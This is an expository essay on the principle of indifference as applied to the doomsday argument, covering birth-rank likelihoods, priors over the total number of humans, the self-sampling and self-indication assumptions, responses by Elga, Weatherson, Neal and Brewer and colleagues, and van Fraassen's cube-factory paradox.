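# The principle of indifference applied to birth rank and to the total number of people

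## The doomsday argument and the two places where indifference enters

The principle of indifference is the rule that we should assign equal degrees of belief to several possibilities when our evidence does not distinguish between them. For example, someone who knows that a die has six faces, and knows nothing that favours one face over another, should believe to degree 1/6 that any given face will land upward. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace made this idea the basis of his theory of chance in the early nineteenth century. He reduced events to cases about which one is equally undecided and then counted the favourable ones. John Maynard Keynes gave the rule its present name in 1921, in *A Treatise on Probability*, and restricted it to situations in which no knowledge points to unequal probabilities.

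The doomsday argument applies this rule to the future of humanity. Its proponents treat a person's place in the sequence of all human births rather like the outcome of a die roll. From that place they infer that fewer people will ever live than ordinary estimates of risk suggest, and that humanity will probably end sooner. Most people who encounter the argument suspect it contains a mistake, but they disagree about where.

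Credence is degree of belief, measured from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A person's birth rank, r, is their place in the order of all human births, so the first human has rank 1. N is the total number of people who will ever have been born. Demographers can estimate r very roughly for people alive today, but N also depends on how many people are born in the future.

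The prior is one's credence in a hypothesis before taking some piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is one's credence in it afterwards. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. People easily confuse it with the posterior. Wet pavement is very probable if a water main has burst, but seeing wet pavement doesn't by itself make a burst main very probable. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior of each hypothesis is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of these products over all the hypotheses.

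### The calculation

In *The Doomsday Argument*, Nick Bostrom (2002) explains the inference with two urns that look the same from outside. One holds ten balls and the other a million, numbered from 1 upwards. A fair coin selects an urn, and a ball drawn at random from it is number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one, so credence that the coin selected the small urn should rise from 50% to 99.999%.

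The doomsday argument replaces the balls with people. Suppose that either 200 billion people will ever be born (H1) or 200 trillion will (H2). After considering risks such as wars and asteroids, but not yet your own place in history, you give H1 a credence of 5% and H2 95%. You then take into account that you are roughly the 60 billionth human.

To apply Bayes' theorem, you need the probability of having that rank on each hypothesis. In the urn case, the physical draw determines this probability. No such draw assigns birth ranks, so proponents instead assume indifference between ranks and give each rank from 1 to N credence 1/N, given a total of N. This is the 1/N rule, and with it the calculation runs as follows.

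| | Prior | Likelihood of your rank | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H1: 200 billion people | 0.05 | 1/(200 billion) = 5 × 10⁻¹² | 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.981 |
| H2: 200 trillion people | 0.95 | 1/(200 trillion) = 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 4.75 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.019 |

The two products add up to 2.5475 × 10⁻¹³, and dividing 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ by that sum gives 0.981, so credence in the smaller total rises from 5% to about 98%.

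The source of the jump is easier to see in odds. The prior odds of H1 to H2 were 1 to 19. Your rank is a thousand times more probable on H1 than on H2, because H1 has 200 billion people and H2 has 200 trillion. So the posterior odds are 1,000 to 19 in favour of H1.

Any rank up to 200 billion, not just 60 billion, would have given the same 98%, while a higher rank would have ruled out H1. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, likewise write the likelihood as proportional to 1/N if N is at least as large as the rank, and zero otherwise. The philosopher Bradley Monton (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, makes the argument without the rank. He uses the property of being alone in a particular office in Lexington, Kentucky, during one particular minute of August 2001. The two hypotheses disagree only about the long-term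 future, so they agree that one person has this property. The chance that this person is you is 1 in 200 billion on H1 and 1 in 200 trillion on H2, which again gives 98%.

*Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* (Kopf, Krtouš and Page, 1994) describes a naive way of using a birth rank without the 1/N rule, which is to discard every total smaller than the rank and rescale the credences in the rest. In the two-hypothesis case, both totals exceed the rank of 60 billion, so the credences stay at 5% and 95%. The doomsday argument's surprising result therefore comes entirely from the factor of 1/N.

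### Leslie's version and Gott's

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter was the first to think of the doomsday argument. Carter (2022) recalled presenting it at a meeting in Cambridge when he was 40, which puts it in the early 1980s, but he did not publish it. The philosopher John Leslie, who had heard rumours of Carter's argument from the physicist Frank Tipler, set it out in print in 1989 and became its most prolific defender. The physicist Holger Nielsen published a variant the same year. Kopf and colleagues credit him with discovering the argument independently, though Bostrom thinks he may have heard of it through Tipler. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott developed his own version independently and published it in *Nature* in 1993.

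The table shows Leslie's version. He asks for a prior based on evidence about the actual dangers to humanity and then corrects it for birth rank. He defends a shift in credence, so the final credence depends on the prior. Someone who starts with a credence of 1 in 100,000 in H1 ends at about 1%, which is a thousandfold increase but still no reason to expect the end soon. Leslie also thought that people could improve the odds by reducing the dangers, so he read the result as a call for caution.

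Gott argued that if nothing is special about the moment at which someone observes a thing, that moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in the thing's lifetime, and so has a 95% probability of falling in the middle 95%. At the start of that middle stretch, 1/40 of the lifetime has passed and 39/40 remains, and at the end these fractions are reversed. The remaining time should therefore be between 1/39 of the past time and 39 times the past time. Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and the formula gives it between about ten weeks and 312 more years. It fell twenty years later. Bostrom applies the same formula to human births, taking 60 billion past births, and gets between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion births still to come.

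That reasoning uses no prior, which Bostrom regards as a fatal flaw. He imagines a gang that is going to blow up Stonehenge tonight and already has the explosives in its truck. For its members, the monument's age is a poor guide to its future. Humanity's case is similar, since we know a good deal that bears on how long it might last. The objection is fair against Gott's 1993 paper, but Kopf and colleagues report that Gott later said he had been adopting a prior proportional to 1/N all along. That is a general-purpose prior for somebody who knows nothing about N except that it is positive.

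### Indifference between ranks, indifference between totals

Leslie and Gott agree on the 1/N rule but disagree about the totals, so indifference can enter the argument in two places. The first question is whether, given that N people will ever be born, you may be equally confident in each rank from 1 to N. The second is whether you may be equally confident in each possible value of N. Answering the first does not settle the second. Bostrom's example gives two possible totals unequal prior probabilities, 5% and 95%, and the calculation still works.

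In *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, Benétreau-Dupin (2014) separates the two steps in Gott's argument and changes the one about ranks. Suppose you expected to be born in the first tenth of humanity instead of being indifferent about your rank. With Gott's prior over totals, learning your rank would still give you a definite prediction for N, though a different one. So giving up the 1/N rule does not remove the oddity of getting a forecast from almost no information, because that oddity comes partly from the prior.

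The question about totals is also ambiguous in a way that the question about ranks is not, because it can concern your credences before or after you learn your rank. Someone who says "I have no idea how many people there will be" could mean either. Suppose you are indifferent between H1 and H2. If you gave them equal credence before taking your rank into account, the odds of 1 to 1 become 1,000 to 1 in favor of H1, the smaller total, and you should now be 99.9% confident in it. If you give them equal credence now, knowing your rank, then by the 1/N rule you must have started with a credence of only about 0.1% in H1. Anyone who accepts the 1/N rule therefore cannot be indifferent in both senses.

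It is a little strange to ask what you should believe "before" learning your birth rank, since nobody forms opinions about human extinction and then discovers that they live in the twenty-first century. Bostrom treats the question as a matter of dividing up the evidence. You set aside your rank, work out what it would be reasonable to believe given everything else you know, and then add the rank back in. The order in which you consider your evidence should not affect your conclusion. But it is hard to describe a person who lacks the rank and has all the other evidence. Bostrom tries a case in which you learn that a million other species much like ours exist, so you don't know your rank among all intelligent beings. He concludes that the case fails because you would still know your rank within your own species. Anyone who defends asking what to believe before learning your rank has to accept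 an imaginary state of ignorance that nobody has fully described.

There is also disagreement about whether that state already includes the fact that you exist. Kopf and colleagues argue that the more natural starting point is the probability that a history has N people in it, whether or not you are one of them. Learning that you exist should then favour larger totals in proportion to their size, because a longer history offers more places in which you might turn up. This is the self-indication assumption. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* applies the same correction to the same pair of totals. Multiplying the priors by the number of people changes the odds on H1 from 1 to 19 into 1 to 19,000. Learning your rank then multiplies the odds by 1,000, which brings them back to 1 to 19, or 5%. Leslie rejected the correction on the ground that we were never souls waiting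 for bodies, with a better chance of getting one the more bodies there were to be.

### How many people so far

All of these calculations need a value for r, and the published values differ by a factor of two or more. The most widely circulated comes from the Population Reference Bureau (PRB), a demographic research organisation in Washington, whose *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates about 117 billion births as of 2022. It starts with two people in 190,000 BCE, assumes steady growth between a handful of benchmark populations, and applies an assumed birth rate to each period. About 55 billion of the births fall before the year 1, a period with hardly any data.

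The latest recount, Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?*, published in January 2026 on a personal project site, gives a lower total of 66 billion, with a plausible range of 55 to 82 billion. Most of the difference from PRB's estimate comes from one assumption about birth rates. PRB uses 80 births a year per thousand people for the whole period up to the year 1, which implies a life expectancy of about twelve years if the population is roughly constant. Random Lives found no documented population whose life expectancy stayed that low for long, and it uses about 24 years for farming societies. That criticism looks right, although PRB thinks its own method, if anything, gives too low a total. The method of calculation also matters. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* applies two methods to the same older figures and gets 93 billion from one and more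 than 140 billion from the other. Brewer and colleagues, writing later in 2026, simply use 50 billion.

The choice among these figures doesn't affect the two-hypothesis calculation, since all of them are below 200 billion, but it does affect forecasts in Gott's style, which scale directly with birth rank. Scientific American's *Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years* multiplies 117 billion by 20 and concludes, with 95% confidence, that no more than 2.34 trillion people will ever live. With 66 billion, the same reasoning gives 1.32 trillion.

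The round value r = 100 billion lies between the PRB figure and the recount and is accurate enough for everything that follows. Calculations that need a ceiling on the total use 100 trillion, a thousand times r. At the recent rate of about 130 million births a year, humanity would take about 770,000 years to reach that ceiling.

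## Why each rank is given credence 1/N

The 1/N rule requires that, in the state of knowledge from which you work out the likelihood, you have no more reason to expect one rank than another. This gives each rank credence 1/N only if you have exactly one rank and the number of ranks is finite. People who defend the rule often say that there is nothing special about their own rank. The rule doesn't need this to be true as a claim about history, where it is doubtful, since anyone alive now belongs to the first few generations with nuclear weapons and space travel.

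### The derivation

Suppose that the total number of people who will ever be born is N, which is finite. Exactly one of the ranks from 1 to N is yours, so your credences in "I am number 1", "I am number 2" and so on up to "I am number N" add up to 1. The evidence you are using favours none of these ranks over the others, so by the principle of indifference the credences are all equal, and each is 1/N. This derivation assumes that credences in incompatible possibilities add, which the philosopher John Norton denies for cases of complete ignorance.

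If you allow that you might never have been born, your credences in the N ranks add up to the probability that you were born, b, and each rank gets b/N. If b is the same for every total, it cancels when you compare totals, and the doomsday argument is unaffected. But if b grows in proportion to N, as the self-indication assumption implies, it cancels the 1/N, and learning your rank doesn't favor the smaller total.

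If infinitely many people will be born, giving every birth rank the same credence violates countable additivity, the axiom that the probability that one of an infinite list of incompatible possibilities is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, gives an example. A villain has made infinitely many copies of a woman called Morgan and written a serial number on each copy in invisible ink. Morgan is certain to have some serial number, so her credences should sum to 1. But if she gives every number the same credence, the sum is infinite when that credence is above zero and zero when it is zero.

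The mathematician Bruno de Finetti was prepared to give up that axiom to allow an even spread over all the whole numbers. Weatherson thinks the consequences are unacceptable. Suppose Morgan has a second number on her right leg, which could also be any whole number from zero up. If she learns that the left number is 57, only 58 possible values of the right number are no larger than 57, and infinitely many are larger, so she should be certain that the right number is larger. She can reason the same way for any left number. But she can equally well start from the right number, and then she should be certain that the left number is larger.

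In *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, Builes would rather give up countable additivity than indifference, but also offers a principle restricted to worlds in which only finitely many positions fit your evidence. Each of n such positions then gets credence 1/n. A defender of the 1/N rule can accept the same restriction, but the rule then gives no guidance to someone who thinks the human future might be endless.

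The premise that your evidence favours no rank is false of your actual evidence, because you know roughly how many people came before you. With that knowledge, your credence in a rank of about 60 to 120 billion is close to 1 whether 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live, so your rank is equally likely under either total. The factor of 1/N appears only if you set aside your rank, as Bostrom proposes, along with everything that would reveal it, such as the date, the existence of telephones and the size of the world's cities.

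### Credence without a draw

In the urn example, the chance of drawing ball 7 from the ten-ball urn is one in ten because somebody reaches in without looking and ball 7 is no easier to grasp than the others. You could check this figure by repeating the draw a few thousand times, but nobody can check the 1/N figure for birth rank by repeating births.

People often assign equal credences without a physical draw, though. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, uses the 1,341,735th digit of π as an example. Whether the digit is even is not a matter of chance, but someone who hasn't looked it up can reasonably give even and odd a credence of 1/2 each. Brewer and colleagues use a game show in which a prize lies behind one of three doors. A contestant should start with a credence of 1/3 in each door, but need not believe that the producers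 chose one at random. To apply this to observers, they imagine a professor writing a program that will analyse its user's memories. If the universe contains N observers, the professor can't predict which of them will be the user.

Both kinds of probability go into Bayes' theorem in the same way, but they have different justifications. You can justify the one in ten by describing the urn, but you can justify the 1/N only by describing the evidence and arguing that it is symmetrical.

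People also confuse the probability of the rank given the total with the probability of the total given the rank. *The Doomsday Argument* describes a Mr Simpson who draws ball 7 and still offers even odds on which urn it came from, because he thinks the probability of drawing it was 50% for each urn. Bostrom suggests asking him what he would have said after drawing the ball but before looking at it. If he would have given the correct chances then, he should accept the shift towards the small urn now.

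The 1/N rule gives only the probability of each rank given the total. For a fixed N, these probabilities add up to 1 over the ranks from 1 to N, because you must have one of those ranks. For a fixed rank r, the sum of 1/N over all totals from r upwards is 1/r + 1/(r + 1) + 1/(r + 2) + ..., which grows without limit. So 1/N can't be your credence that N people will ever live. That credence also depends on your prior over totals.

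### Symmetry and the number of people who would be right

Bostrom treats the rule as a case of the self-sampling assumption, under which you should reason as if you were randomly drawn from all the actual members of your reference class. Your reference class is the set of individuals among whom you count your own position, and people disagree about how to choose it. If it consists of all N humans, each rank gets credence 1/N.

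Bostrom's case for the assumption, in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, begins with a dungeon of 100 cells, each holding one prisoner. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. The prisoners know this, but not the colour of their own cells. Most people Bostrom asked agreed that each prisoner should be 90% confident of being in a blue cell. How the prisoners got there makes no difference, and they might even have been in their cells since the beginning of the universe.

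One reason for the 90% is symmetry. Each prisoner's evidence fits all 100 cells equally well, and 90 of them are blue. Builes defends the same idea with a case in which you and an exact duplicate are in two indistinguishable rooms. You could consistently give a credence of 0.281 to being in the first room, but that figure would be arbitrary in a way that 1/2 is not. You also couldn't prefer the first room as the simpler hypothesis, as scientists prefer simpler theories, because both rooms are occupied whichever one you are in. And if you favored the first room, your duplicate would favor it just as strongly, so one of you would be favoring the wrong room.

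The other reason is that more people would be right. If every prisoner bets on blue, 90 of them win, whereas if they all flip coins, about 50 do. Bostrom admits that this isn't enough. If a rule told each prisoner by name how to bet (Harry Smith on red, Geraldine Truman on blue, and so on), all 100 would win, but nobody in the dungeon could identify that rule. Being certain of blue whenever most cells are blue also produces 90 winners, but it would leave the other ten willing to stake everything they had on a falsehood.

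The argument is stronger when it is put in terms of bets. Suppose that all the prisoners have the same credence p that they are in a blue cell, so each will buy or sell for £p a ticket that pays £1 if they are. The 100 tickets pay out £90 in total. If p is 0.95, a bookmaker can sell them the tickets for £95, and as a group they lose £5. If p is 0.5, the bookmaker can buy the tickets from them for £50, and the group loses £40. The group avoids a certain loss only if p is 0.9. The same calculation works for ranks. If N people each have credence p that they are number 7, they will buy or sell N tickets for a total of N × p pounds, and exactly one ticket pays £1, so the group avoids a certain loss only if p = 1/N.

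No individual is certain to lose money, so the argument is persuasive only if you care about the group. Bostrom adds that a prisoner who went through the experiment many times would expect to lose money by betting at any other odds. This doesn't apply to birth ranks, because each person is born only once.

The prisoners in the dungeon all live at the same time, but Leslie also gives an example in which people live at different times. Three people receive an emerald in one century, and 5,000 others receive one several centuries later. You have an emerald but don't know which century you are in. If everyone with an emerald bets on the later century, 5,000 win and three lose, so your credence in the later century should be 5,000/5,003, or 99.94%. In another example, experimenters rear three people of one sex in one century and 5,000 of the other sex many centuries later. You know that you are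 female, but not which sex is in the larger batch. If everyone bets that the larger batch shares their sex, 5,000 again win and three lose. Leslie thinks it is a mistake to reply that you were bound to find yourself female and so have learned nothing about the batches.

Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver tested the rule by imagining that everyone in a history uses it. In their example, the population dies out after 1,000 people, each of whom guesses that the total will be at most twice their own rank. Everyone from number 500 onwards is right, which is 501 people, and Korb and Oliver thought this a very poor record. Bostrom replies in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* that the guess had only even odds of being right. If people guess at most three times their own rank, 667 of them are right, and with thirty times, 967 are. A Cro-Magnon who made such a guess would have been wrong,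 but a method that is right for most people can still mislead a few. But these figures are shares of the ranks in a single history, and the probability that a person with a known rank is right also depends on the prior over totals.

In the dungeon and in both of Leslie's examples, the number of people is the same under every hypothesis. The doomsday argument compares hypotheses under which the number differs, so Bostrom needs a case of that kind, which he calls Incubator. A machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the machine creates one man, with a black beard. If it lands heads, the machine creates two men in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. You are in a dark room. The light comes on, and you see that your beard is black. By the self-sampling assumption, the probability of a black beard is 1 given tails and 1/2 given heads, so your credence in tails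 rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

If your credence in heads starts at 1/2, seeing a black beard should lower it, even though the coin was fair and a black beard was possible either way. A white beard would have proved that the coin landed heads, and if one of the two things you might see would raise your credence in heads, the other must lower it. In the dark, the probability of a black beard is 3/4 and that of a white one is 1/4, so your average credence in heads after seeing your beard is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, the same as before. But this consistency alone doesn't show that your credence in tails should be 2/3 after you see a black beard. Someone who accepts the self-indication assumption starts with a credence of 1/3 in tails and ends with 1/2, which is equally consistent.

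### Elga's principle and why birth ranks fall outside it

*Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Elga 2004) gives a careful statement of indifference between positions. It uses centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world with one person and one time marked in it, so it specifies who and when you are as well as what the world is like. Elga calls two centred worlds similar if they belong to the same possible world and the marked people can't tell their situations apart. His principle is that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence. In the paper's title case, Dr Evil learns that somebody has created a duplicate of him, with the same apparent memories and current experiences. Elga concludes that Dr Evil should be equally confident that he is the duplicate and that he is Dr Evil.

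Elga's argument for equal credence doesn't simply appeal to symmetry. Researchers duplicate a man named Al while he sleeps. They also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and the result makes no difference to the duplication. When Al wakes up, he doesn't know whether the coin landed heads or tails, or whether he is Al or the duplicate, so there are four possibilities. His credence in heads should be 10%, and it should still be 10% if he supposes that he is Al. Elga argues that it should also be 10% if he supposes that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

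These conditions determine all four credences. Heads-and-Al must be a ninth as probable as tails-and-Al and a ninth as probable as tails-and-duplicate, so the two tails possibilities are equally probable. Together they have probability 90%, so each gets 45%. Heads-and-Al therefore gets 5%, which leaves 5% for heads-and-duplicate. Adding the two possibilities in which he is Al, 45% and 5%, Al should be 50% confident that he is Al.

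The condition about "heads and Al, or tails and duplicate" is the controversial one. Elga supports it by imagining that the researchers let only one of the two wake up, Al if the coin lands heads and the duplicate if it lands tails, and put the other into a coma. Elga thinks that Al, on waking, has learned nothing relevant to the coin, so his credence in heads should stay at 10%. Weatherson disagrees because Al has new experiences on waking and doesn't know that they are irrelevant to who he is. Weatherson compares him to Jane, who knows that Mack rolled a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane then learns that Mack's horse won. She knows nothing about the horses, and the die landed on 2 only if horse 2 won. Her credence that it landed on 2 was a firm 1/6 and is now as vague as her opinion of horse 2.

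Even if Elga is right about Al, his principle doesn't apply directly to birth ranks. A person with rank 7 and a person with rank 60 billion can tell their situations apart, because only one of them has seen electric light. Their centred worlds are therefore not similar in Elga's sense. Builes drops the condition about indistinguishable experiences and requires only that both positions be compatible with your evidence, but your evidence rules out your being the seventh human. To derive 1/N from either principle, you have to imagine that all N people have lost every clue to their place in history and so have the same evidence. The principle then gives each of them a credence of 1/N in each rank. Someone who knows the date can reasonably ask why these imagined people's credences should guide their own.

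Leslie's example of the two batches gives a partial answer. The men and women in it have different evidence, and it still seems right to count them together. But they can't work out which batch they are in from their sex, whereas you can work out roughly where you come in history from what you know about your own century.

### Nobody drew me

The most common objection to the 1/N rule is that nobody selected you from a collection of humans. Bostrom agrees, and says the self-sampling assumption doesn't involve a "time-travelling stochastic stork". It specifies conditional credences, and the digit of π shows that you can have those without a random draw. This answers the usual form of the objection, but it gives up a random draw as the easiest justification for equal probabilities. The defence then depends entirely on the evidence being symmetrical across ranks.

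The forum post *Experimental testing* tries to show by experiment that people can treat themselves as random draws. The writer was born in September, the ninth month, doubled nine to estimate that a year has 18 months, and thought this reasonably close. A commenter instead doubled the number of letters in "mosaic", a word from an online generator, and got exactly twelve. Word length has nothing to do with drawing months at random, so passing such a test doesn't establish much.

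In ordinary statistics, selection effects come from a physical process, as when a telephone poll misses people without telephones. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropics* criticizes anthropic thought experiments for failing to connect with selection effects of this kind. The criticism has some force against the word "sample", which suggests a procedure that nobody carried out, but less against a defender who speaks only of credences.

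A related objection is that you could not have been anyone else, such as a sixteenth-century human, so it makes no sense to assign a probability to being one. Bostrom replies that the assumption doesn't imply that you could have been. A digit of π couldn't have been different either, but if you don't know the digit, a credence of 1/2 that it is even is still sensible. The comparison is less helpful in another respect, because everyone knows whether they live in the sixteenth century.

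### Risk and uncertainty

Weatherson's main objection to indifference relies on a distinction that the economist Frank Knight and Keynes both made. A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land but has good reason to assign 1/37 to each slot. Nobody has a comparable reason to assign an exact probability to a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson calls the roulette outcome risky and the attack uncertain. In his view, uncertainty is the normal state, and you need evidence before you can treat something as a risk. An indifference principle removes that requirement by turning a lack of evidence into a precise probability, which you might then use to make decisions.

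Weatherson argues that symmetry does not require precise credences. A person's beliefs can be represented by a set of probability functions, so that Al's credence that he is Al might range from 0.2 to 0.8. Symmetry then requires only that his credence that he is the duplicate cover the same range. With more than two positions, shuffling the positions in any function in the set must also give a function in the set. For birth ranks, this would allow a function that favours early ranks, provided the set also contained the corresponding functions that favour other ranks.

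Builes replies that ranges of credence are no less arbitrary than exact numbers. There is no evident reason for your credence to run from 0.317 to 0.753 rather than from 0.292 to 0.819. The least arbitrary range is from 0 to 1, but if you adopt it, then on the usual way of comparing ranges you are no more confident that 2 + 2 = 4 than that you are in the first of two identical rooms. This reply is good for the rooms, where both occupants have exactly the same evidence, but weaker for birth ranks, because the imagined state of ignorance is described too vaguely for an exact number to be clearly the right response.

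### Conditioning on everything you remember

You also know a great deal about yourself besides your rank, but Bostrom thinks this doesn't affect the argument. A ball drawn from an urn is still a random draw after you have read its number and examined it under a microscope. Similarly, someone with a Swedish passport who is reading a Swedish newspaper on the Stockholm underground should be sure of being Swedish, even though there are more Americans than Swedes. If they didn't know how large the two countries were, being Swedish would be some evidence that Sweden was larger, and learning more about their family tree wouldn't weaken that evidence.

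Neal draws a very different conclusion from the requirement to use all your evidence. He thinks you should condition on everything you remember, even the name of your kindergarten teacher, because irrelevant details do no harm. But he leaves out the "indexical" fact that the memories are yours, so you condition only on the fact that someone with exactly these memories exists somewhere. He calls this method full non-indexical conditioning.

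He illustrates it with an experiment in which you are one of N subjects in separate rooms, where N is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 20. You flip a coin three times and get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on the fact that some subject got this sequence, larger values of N become more probable, because more subjects mean more chances of it. The probability is 0.9% for N = 1 and 6.9% for N = 20. This seems wrong, since you were certain to get some sequence and it shouldn't matter which.

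You also know that the person who got the sequence has your age, hair colour, schooling and taste in food. The probability that a given subject has all these features is a tiny number, ε, so the probability that one of the N subjects has them and gets that sequence is very nearly N × ε/8. The ε/8 cancels, and each value of N gets a probability proportional to N, from 0.5% for one subject to 9.5% for twenty. You get the same answer by asking how likely the experimenters were to recruit you in particular, and then the sequence makes no difference.

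The doomsday argument fails under this method. Your memories include your rank, r. If N is less than r, nobody has that rank, so the probability that a person with your memories exists is zero. If N is at least r, exactly one person has it, and the probability that this person also has the rest of your memories is ε, however many people are born afterwards. The factor of N from the coin experiment disappears because only one person can have rank r. The evidence therefore rules out totals below r and leaves the relative credences of the others unchanged, as does the naive method of discarding totals that are too small. Neal takes equal priors for totals of 100 billion and 100 trillion and a rank of 60 billion. His method leaves both credences at 50%, whereas the 1/N rule lowers credence in the larger total to 0.1%.

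Brewer and colleagues restore the factor of 1/N. They define a reasoner, Alice, by all her memories, including her rank. Like Neal, they hold that the probability that Alice exists is ε if N is at least r, and zero otherwise. But their evidence has a second part, which is that Alice is the one selected from the N people. Given that she exists, this has probability 1/N. For totals of at least r, then:

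P(Alice exists and Alice is selected, given N) = ε × 1/N

So the 1/N comes from the selection step, and the rank contributes only the cut-off at r. The result would be the same if you left the rank out of Alice's description and treated it as separate evidence. She might then turn up in any of N places, so her existence would have probability N × ε, but having that particular rank would contribute another factor of 1/N, which cancels the N.

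Neal considered this possibility in 2006 and called it "full indexical conditioning". He thought it would make sense if each person had a unique "essence" besides their memories and somehow knew what it was, but he saw no reason to believe in essences. Brewer and colleagues treat selection as a way of talking about uniform probabilities, as with the professor who can't predict who will use the program, and they don't appeal to essences.

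Brewer and colleagues, unlike Neal, treat "I am this person" as further evidence, with probability 1/N, even after you have taken into account that a person with exactly your memories exists. They can still agree with him about the prior over totals, the value of ε and the cut-off at r. Imagine a very large number of simulated histories, half with 100 billion people and half with 100 trillion. If you search each history for someone with exactly Alice's memories, you will find her equally often in the small and large ones. If the computer instead picks one person at random from each history and prints their details, Alice will come up a thousand times as often from the small histories. Brewer and colleagues treat your evidence as a printout, while Neal's method treats it as the result of a successful search. The computer prints exactly one person's details however many people there are, which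 is equivalent to the premise that exactly one rank is yours.

Neal argues against the 1/N factor partly by showing what else it would commit you to believing. Suppose an asteroid is about to kill everyone. It will strike the opposite side of the Earth from the island of South Georgia, where you are the only person, so the shock wave will reach you last. Counting deaths from the end, your "death rank" is 1, and by the doomsday reasoning the probability of this is 1/N. You should therefore become more confident that few people have ever lived, and start to consider that the historical population figures are fakes. Or suppose you live in a Himalayan village of about 100 people that you know is the highest settlement in the world, and you have no idea whether the world's population is a few million or a few billion. By the same reasoning, you should now favour a few million by a factor of a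 thousand.

Brewer and colleagues discuss a similar case in which Alice discovers, after a worldwide calamity, that she is the last human alive. They accept that this is evidence for a smaller past population, but give some reasons why that should seem less strange. Alice could hardly know that she was the last, since she would have to rule out survivors everywhere on Earth. She would know only that she had survived, which is some evidence that many others had too. Neal's asteroid case mostly avoids this difficulty, because you can work out the order of deaths from the geography.

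Their better reply is that people know much more about the past population than about the future one, so a factor of 1/N has less effect on beliefs about the past. Suppose Alice had given one chance in a billion to the hypothesis that only 100 million people had ever lived, and nearly all the rest to 100 billion. The thousandfold shift would raise the probability of the first hypothesis to only about one in a million. The effect can therefore be tiny, but Neal objects to there being any effect at all.

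They also point out that unusual data can mislead anyone. Someone born in Monaco who knew nothing else about national populations, and started with a flat prior over each country's share, would be 75% confident that Monaco had more people than the United States. In ordinary statistics, most misleading samples are never collected, whereas real people do have the misleading birthplaces and birth ranks.

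A drawback of Neal's method is that it favours theories with more observers when nothing in your memories fixes your position among all the observers in the universe, because more observers make it more likely that one of them has your memories. Brewer and colleagues apply this to the chance that life arises on a suitable planet. If Alice's prior for this chance gives every factor of ten the same credence, then by Neal's method her existence should make her 99.9% confident that the chance is greater than one in a thousand. With the selection step, she learns little more than that the universe was likely to contain at least one observer. Neal thinks a preference for theories with more observers may well be justified if the theories agree about the size of the universe and differ only in how densely observers populate it.

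Leslie's thought experiments can't settle whether to include the selection step, because it changes the answer only when the hypotheses disagree about how many people there are. In the case of the two batches, there are 5,000 chances for a woman with your memories to exist if the larger batch is female and three if the smaller one is, so Neal's method gives odds of 5,000 to 3. The selection step divides both numbers by 5,003, which leaves the odds the same. In Incubator, where the coin determines how many people there are, your credence in tails after seeing your black beard is 1/2 by Neal's method and 2/3 with the selection step.

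## How redescribing the possibilities changes what indifference recommends

The principle of indifference gives equal credence to each possibility on a list, so the result depends on how you draw up the list. The derivation of the 1/N rule assumed that the possibilities should be listed by rank. For many other quantities, several lists are equally good, and equal credence over one means unequal credence over another.

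### The cube factory

In "Indifference", a chapter of *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), Bas van Fraassen describes a factory that makes iron cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. He asks how probable it is that a cube's side is at most 1 cm. If we simplify the numbers by treating 2 cm as one unit, the question is how probable it is that the side is at most 1/2.

A factory makes cubes with side lengths between 0 and 1, and you know nothing else about it. If you spread your credence evenly over the possible lengths, you should be 1/2 confident that a given cube has a side of at most 1/2. But a cube has a side of at most 1/2 exactly when its faces have an area of at most 1/4, and the possible areas also run from 0 to 1. If you spread your credence evenly over areas instead, you should be only 1/4 confident that the side is at most 1/2. The same cubes have a volume of at most 1/8, so an even spread over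 volumes gives 1/8.

These descriptions fit exactly the same cubes, so they express a single proposition. You have no more reason to spread your credence evenly over length than over area or volume. But these three choices give the proposition credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and you can't hold all three at once.

### Why an even spread doesn't stay even

A density is a function that describes how credence is spread over a continuous quantity. The area under its curve between two values is your credence that the quantity lies between them. An even spread from 0 to 1 has a density of 1 throughout.

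Suppose x has density f, and y = g(x) for some smooth, increasing function g. Your credence that y lies in a short interval must equal your credence that x lies in the corresponding interval. Where g stretches the scale, the same credence covers a longer interval, so the density falls in proportion. This gives the change-of-variable formula:

density of y = f(x) / g′(x), where x is the value for which g(x) = y

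For a cube with side x, the volume is g(x) = x³, so g′(x) = 3x². If length has a density of 1, volume has a density of 1/(3x²). This is 4/3 at a side of 1/2 and 1/3 at a side of 1, so an even spread over lengths gives small volumes a higher density than large ones. An even spread over volumes gives length a density of 3x², which is higher for long sides. An even spread stays even only if g′ is the same everywhere, as when you change from centimetres to inches.

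No uneven density stays the same under every relabelling of the quantity. Suppose that x and x³ had the same distribution. Since x is at most 1/2 exactly when x³ is at most 1/8, your credence that x is at most 1/2 would have to equal your credence that x is at most 1/8, leaving no credence for values between 1/8 and 1/2. Other powers of x give the same result for any other pair of values strictly between 0 and 1. All your credence would have to be on exactly 0 and exactly 1, so you would be certain that the factory makes either cubes of the maximum size or cubes of no size.

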